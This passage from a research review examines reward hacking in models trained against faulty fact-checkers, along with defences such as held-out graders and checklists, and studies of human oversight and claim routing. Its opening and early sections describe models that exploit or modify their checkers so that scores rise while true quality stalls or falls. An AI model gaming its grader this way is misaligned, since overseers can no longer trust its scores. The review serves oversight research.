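Training a model against a faulty checker doesn't always lower the true quality of its output. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such training, distinguishes a plateau, in which the true reward stalls while the checker's score keeps rising, from a divergence, in which the true reward falls. It also describes rebounds, in which a model that can modify its checker fails to exploit it, stops trying, and later succeeds. Many models never learn to exploit the checker. In one set of experiments the review covers, only two of eight models learned to do so without first seeing examples.

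### Defences with evidence behind them

A stronger checker helps a great deal. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as the training grader, the panel rejected between 15% and 21% of the new credits on medical questions, with no upward trend. The direction of a checker's errors also matters. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model against deliberately damaged checkers while an exact checker scored every answer. One checker that accepted answers too readily lowered the true reward in every repeat, and a second did more harm. A developer who makes a checker stricter should still watch for the opposite problem, a model that declines to answer.

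Held-out checkers, which grade answers but never supply the reward, are the best-supported way to notice a model exploiting its grader. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training score kept rising while the held-out panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A developer watching the held-out scores could have stopped training at the right time.

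But the held-out checker needs to measure something different, not just run on a different model. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models for training and testing, but both versions of VeriScore counted filler as a success. Only GPT-4o's comparison of whole answers revealed the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same problem with their stronger grader. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original, and ratings for factual correctness and relevance had fallen. The rubric mostly rewarded answers for including things, so judges who followed it would not penalize an extra paragraph of doubtful claims.

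The evidence for relevance terms is mixed. They raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% in the original experiment but made no measurable difference in the shorter replication. A more direct approach is to list what the answer should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* samples eight answers to each question from the untrained model, checks their claims against Wikipedia and keeps the important supported ones as a checklist. The reward combines how much of the checklist an answer covers with an estimate of how truthful the answer is.

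Training a 14-billion-parameter model with only the truthfulness part of the reward raised its FActScore from 46.8% to 69.6%, but its recall on one benchmark fell from 0.66 to 0.37. On another benchmark, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 37% of the time. When the checklist made up half the reward, FActScore reached 61.2% and the win rate reached 95%. Filler can raise an answer's average truthfulness, but it can't satisfy checklist items. The checklist contains only facts that the untrained model could already state, so it can't reward a model for finding out something new.

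The case for refreshing the test claims is strong, but it has the least direct evidence. FEVER 2.0 showed that new claims can expose weaknesses the old test set missed, and that one round of repair fixes only some of them. None of the training experiments measured what happens when a developer keeps refreshing the test claims.

A sensible test would periodically sample claims from the model's latest answers, label them, and compare the checker's error rate on them with its rate on the original set. If the checker misses 5% of the old false claims and 30% of the new ones, the model has probably shifted towards false claims that the checker tends to miss. The comparison should continue until training ends, since the error rate can rise later even if early results look good.

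## Deciding which claims go to a person

A checker can send the claims it is likely to get wrong to a person. This helps only if the overseer can tell which claims those are and the person does better on them than the checker, and there are reasons to doubt both.

### What checkers still get wrong

Three competitions give the best public record of where checkers fail on real claims. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the first. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes the second, which used new claims and set tighter limits on computing. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, on claims that combine text with an image.

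All three used claims that journalists had already checked. They kept the AVeriTeC dataset's four verdicts, including "not enough information" (NEI) and "conflicting evidence", and its rule that a correct verdict earns no credit without adequate evidence.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test claims | About 2,200 | 1,000 | 352, with images |
| Models allowed | Any | Open models on one graphics card, one minute per claim | Any |
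| Evidence needed for credit | Wording similar to the annotators' | More than half of the annotators' facts | About 30% of the annotators' evidence |
| Baseline | 11% | 20% | 11% |
| Best system | 63% | 33% | 55% |

Stricter scoring seems to explain more of the drop in scores between 2024 and 2025 than weaker models do. The 2024 winner used GPT-4o, while the 2025 winner used an open model with 14 billion parameters. When Akhtar and colleagues put GPT-4o into the 2025 winner's system instead, the system's score fell from 33% to 27%, though they hadn't tuned it for GPT-4o.

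The 2024 scores were probably also too high. For some claims, the web pages that the organisers supplied included journalists' fact-checks of those same claims. The evidence score was almost uncorrelated with people's ratings of the same evidence. In one case, a system's evidence contradicted the annotators' figures but scored well because the wording was similar. The 2025 measure, which uses a language model to compare individual facts, had a correlation of about 0.4 with people's ratings of how much of the annotators' evidence a system had found.

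Comparisons within a year are more useful. The table shows how each winner did on different kinds of claim. The counts for 2026 are calculated from published percentages.

| Kind of claim | 2024 winner | 2025 winner | 2026 winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event or property | 64% | 40% | 54% |
| Numerical | 58% | 17% | 80% (5 claims) |
| Causal | 64% | 41% | 83% (12 claims) |
| Labelled supported | 64% | 18% | 65% |
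| Labelled refuted | 73% | 40% | 57% |
| Labelled NEI | 12% | 10% | 0% (21 claims) |
| Labelled conflicting | 19% | 6% | 29% (7 claims) |

In 2025, the seven systems did worst on numerical claims, averaging 16%, compared with 30% on claims about events and properties. This is surprising because the organisers describe numerical claims as more straightforward to verify than most. They suspect that the new evidence score widened the gap. A system that reaches the right verdict from a different but valid statistic may get no credit, so some of these failures may not be errors. In 2024, under the looser score, the average system did equally well on both types.

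Causal claims show the clearest sign that stronger models have closed a gap, although the evidence is thin. In 2026 the two best systems, both built on Google's Gemini models, got 10 and 8 of the 12 causal claims right. The four weakest, including the baseline, got one or two each. There were too few numerical claims to draw a conclusion. The winner got four of the five right, and the runner-up, with almost the same overall score, got one.

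No system in 2025 scored above 10% on NEI or conflicting claims. In 2026 most systems scored close to zero on both, and the baseline did best on NEI claims, getting about 4 of 21 right. The organisers say this matches the 2024 results, but one 2024 system, Dunamu-ml, scored 31% on NEI claims.

These low scores partly reflect the rules. In FEVER, an NEI verdict needed no evidence, but here a system had to find the same inconclusive evidence as the annotators. The competitions also gave teams little reason to work on the NEI and conflicting verdicts, which applied to only 5.9% of the claims in 2025, while 72% were refuted. In 2024, one team, Papelo, found that its model chose these two verdicts too often, so it blocked both and finished fifth of 21.

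A better indication comes from people who read the evidence the systems had found. When these readers judged it insufficient, the systems had still answered "supported" or "refuted" about 70% of the time in both 2024 and 2025. The samples were small (about 68 and 37 such cases), and the readers were mostly members of competing teams. Still, an overseer who sends a person only the claims that the checker marks NEI would miss most of the claims for which the evidence is insufficient.

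Newer models may have improved on this, since the best judge in Xu's tests rarely gave a definite verdict on NEI claims. Every model Xu tested still had trouble with conflicting evidence.

### What people do with a machine's verdict

Sending a claim to a person usually means showing them what the checker found, and this can make their judgment worse.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 people in the United States. Some participants saw only the headlines. Others also saw fact-checks by people, saw fact-checks by ChatGPT, or could choose whether to see ChatGPT's. About half were asked whether they believed each headline, and the rest whether they would share it. The main measure was:

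discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed

Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's checks lowered it by 4.5 points when participants had to see them, though that drop could be due to chance, and barely changed it when viewing them was optional.

ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines but only 3 of the 20 true ones. It was unsure about 13 of the true headlines and called the other 4 false. Most of the benefit of the human checks came from increasing belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT's checks rarely did. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people distrust machines, since ChatGPT may just have given them less useful information.

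Some of ChatGPT's answers made readers' beliefs less accurate. Belief in true headlines fell by 13 points when ChatGPT labeled them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when it gave an unsure answer, perhaps because readers took "unsure" to mean "possibly true". The size of the second effect is uncertain because only two headlines were in that group, but an overseer still can't assume that an inconclusive label is harmless.

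A reviewer will usually see the checker's reasons as well as its verdict. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested how much such reasons helped 80 crowdworkers, who each judged 20 claims written to fool people. With no help, the crowdworkers were right 59% of the time. Ten passages from Wikipedia raised this to 73%, and an explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same passages raised it to 74%. Reading the explanation took 1.0 minute per claim, compared with 2.5 minutes for the passages.

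That looks like a good bargain until the results are split by whether ChatGPT was right.

| What people saw | ChatGPT's explanation right | ChatGPT's explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help. Suppose the explanation is right with probability p. Explanations and passages then lead to equal accuracy when

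0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) = 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 0.70. ChatGPT was right on 78% of these claims, so explanations came out slightly ahead. But the claims that an overseer sends to a person are the ones on which the checker is least reliable. If it is right on fewer than 70% of them, its explanations will make reviewers less accurate than the passages alone would.

ChatGPT was also more accurate (78%) than people using its explanations (74%). Si and colleagues tried showing people arguments for both answers, and showing them the explanation with the passages. Both methods made people less likely to follow a wrong explanation, but neither made them more accurate overall than the passages alone. They used GPT-3.5. A current model would be wrong less often, but its wrong explanations would probably be at least as convincing.

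More time doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions each, about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Its accuracy was 75%.

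After researching GPT-4's answers, participants were more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Paying later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this increase. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any part of an answer made people trust its conclusion. Participants' final accuracy was 74%, about what they would have got by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. The half who also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4 scored 73%.

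Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answers and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while another two scored below 60%. The group was small and its members weren't randomly assigned, but its best results suggest that seeing an answer first may hold back good researchers.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the experiment by Bowman's team in which people chatting with an unreliable assistant did better than the assistant alone. On the exam questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the gain may have come from people answering the questions they knew the answers to and deferring to the assistant on the rest. If so, a reviewer's knowledge of the subject matters more than skill at cross-examining a model.

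### Does an opposing argument help a biased reviewer?

Reviewers may also have strong opinions about a claim before they see any evidence. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers, and in others a single copy argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. The models had sources to cite, the participants could ask questions, and a session took about 11 minutes.

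| Participants | Debate: accuracy before and after | Single adviser: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Mainstream views | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptics | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |

Debate helped both groups about equally. Its advantage over a single adviser was 15 points for people with mainstream views and 5 points for sceptics, though the 5-point advantage could be due to chance.

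Among participants who started out right and heard the single adviser argue for the wrong answer, only 49% were still right at the end. The figure was 40% among those with mainstream views. Debate made people less likely to abandon correct answers, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

An adviser that is wrong half the time is a much worse guide than a real checker, so this comparison makes debate look better than it should, as it did in the experiments with model judges. Rahman and colleagues also had no group that read the sources without an adviser. Si and colleagues found that arguments for both answers helped no more than the passages alone. Debate is a good protection against one-sided persuasion, but these experiments provide no evidence that it works better than giving a reviewer the sources.

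A person is not always a better judge than a model. On its own, GPT-4o judged the same kind of debate correctly 70% of the time, the same as the human participants. When told to take on a participant's background and beliefs, it was right 77% to 79% of the time. A human reviewer is most useful when they have something the checker lacks, such as expertise, access to a private source or the authority to decide how precise a claim needs to be.

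### What professional fact-checkers ask for

Crowdworkers may be a poor guide to how trained reviewers behave. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten professional fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents in mid-2024. They asked each participant to go through a recent claim step by step and describe any automated tools they had used.

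The fact-checkers wanted explanations that let someone else repeat the check. They wanted each explanation to trace the path from evidence to verdict, point to specific evidence, and state what is uncertain and what information is missing. A fluent summary with a confidence score provides little of this. In earlier research cited by Warren and colleagues, written explanations helped ordinary people detect false information but didn't help journalists. Professionals also have some reason for their scepticism. Journalists who tested one automated tool found that it classified only 59% of claims correctly and that 58% of the evidence sentences it returned were relevant.

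Fact-checking organisations have had more success using automation to find claims than to judge them. Adair, Stencel and colleagues report in *The human touch in automated fact-checking* that algorithms saved journalists considerable time during the 2018 US midterm elections by sifting through large amounts of online content, though people still did the checking. Cost limits what these organisations can adopt, which is one reason the 2025 competition required systems that could run on a single graphics card. These accounts predate the models of late 2026, so they may understate how much checking organisations now automate.

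An overseer of AI output needs less help choosing claims, since a program can extract all of them. But professional fact-checkers' requirements also apply well to oversight. For example, a reviewer who can see which searches failed can start with a different one instead of repeating the automated checker's work.

### A routing procedure

A reasonable procedure would combine these findings as follows:

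1. If the checker can't settle a claim, it searches again before anyone else gets involved. If the claimant is a model, the checker also asks for its source.
2. A separate step asks whether the evidence is enough and whether it supports both sides. This doesn't rely on the judge's verdict, because judges often give definite verdicts when they shouldn't.
3. The checker rates how much harm an error in the claim could do. Claims that could do serious harm are "priority" claims, and the rest are "ordinary".
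4. The overseer accepts ordinary claims that have enough support, and sends a random sample of them to a person.
5. The claimant deletes or corrects ordinary claims that the evidence refutes or fails to settle.
6. A person reviews all priority claims, whatever the verdict, and every claim with conflicting evidence.

Deleting an unsettled ordinary claim seems safer than publishing it labeled "unverified", given how readers reacted when ChatGPT was unsure. This removes some true statements, which matters little for a passing detail. But if the claim supports the answer's main conclusion, the overseer should treat it as a priority.

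Developers should adjust the procedure to their own checker's record. If the checker does badly on numerical claims, for example, a person should also look at those it marks as supported. The competition results are a reason to test for this weakness, but they don't show that every checker has it.

The reviewer should first see the claim in its original context, the passages, and a list of the searches that found nothing, but not the checker's verdict. After recording a provisional answer, they should see the verdict, the quotations the checker relied on, and the best evidence for the other side. If they change their answer, they should name the passage that persuaded them.

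Asking reviewers to examine the evidence before they see the model's answer should give them a better basis for disagreeing with it. Participants in both experiments by Recchia and colleagues gave an estimate before they saw the model's answer and still deferred to it, but that estimate was a guess made before they had done any research. None of these studies tested exactly this evidence-first order, so an overseer should compare it with simply showing reviewers the passages.

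### Reviewer hours for 1,000 claims

The following example, in which all the rates are assumed, shows how checking time is divided. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and the automatic steps sort them as in the table. Reading passages takes 3 minutes per claim, slightly more than in the experiment by Si and colleagues. Fresh research takes 20 minutes per claim, as in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues.

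| Group | Claims | False | Action | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, ordinary | 680 | 16 | Accept, but research a random 30 | 10 |
| Supported, priority | 120 | 4 | Person reads the passages | 6 |
| Refuted, ordinary | 60 | 40 | Delete | 0 |
| Refuted, priority | 10 | 7 | Person reads the passages | 0.5 |
| Insufficient evidence, ordinary | 85 | 20 | Delete | 0 |
| Insufficient evidence, priority | 15 | 5 | Person researches the claim | 5 |
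| Conflicting evidence | 30 | 8 | Person researches the claim | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | | 31.5 |

This is about four working days, compared with 333 hours for researching every claim. Suppose the reviewers catch 80% of the false claims they see and wrongly reject 5% of the true ones. Of the 175 claims they must decide, 24 are false, and they miss about 5 of those. Another 16 false claims pass without review. About 828 claims remain, of which 21 (2.5%) are false, down from 10% at the start. The procedure also deletes 85 true ordinary claims.

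Reviewers spend most of their time on the 75 claims that need research, including the random sample. Giving them explanations instead of passages would cut the reading time from 3 minutes per claim to 1, but would save only about 4 hours, too little to justify the risk of misleading them. Researching the 85 ordinary claims with insufficient evidence would add 28 hours and could rescue up to 65 true claims. If a quarter of the accepted claims were numerical, having a person read the passages for all the numerical ones would add 8.5 hours.

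The total time depends most on how specialised the claims are. In the DeepFact pilot, a single difficult claim could take an expert hours. If each of the 45 priority and conflicting claims that need research took two hours, those claims alone would take 90 hours instead of 15. An overseer with a fixed budget would then have to narrow the definition of a priority claim or leave some claims unsettled.

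Researching the random sample takes 10 hours and will usually turn up one false claim or none, because only 16 of the 680 accepted claims are false. The sample is meant to show when the checker's error rate changes. If the claimant learned to exploit the checker and 10% of accepted claims became false, a sample of 30 would contain at least one false claim 96% of the time. Detecting smaller changes takes more data. Over ten batches, the overseer would have 300 researched claims, and finding 7 false ones would put the true rate between about 1% and 5%.
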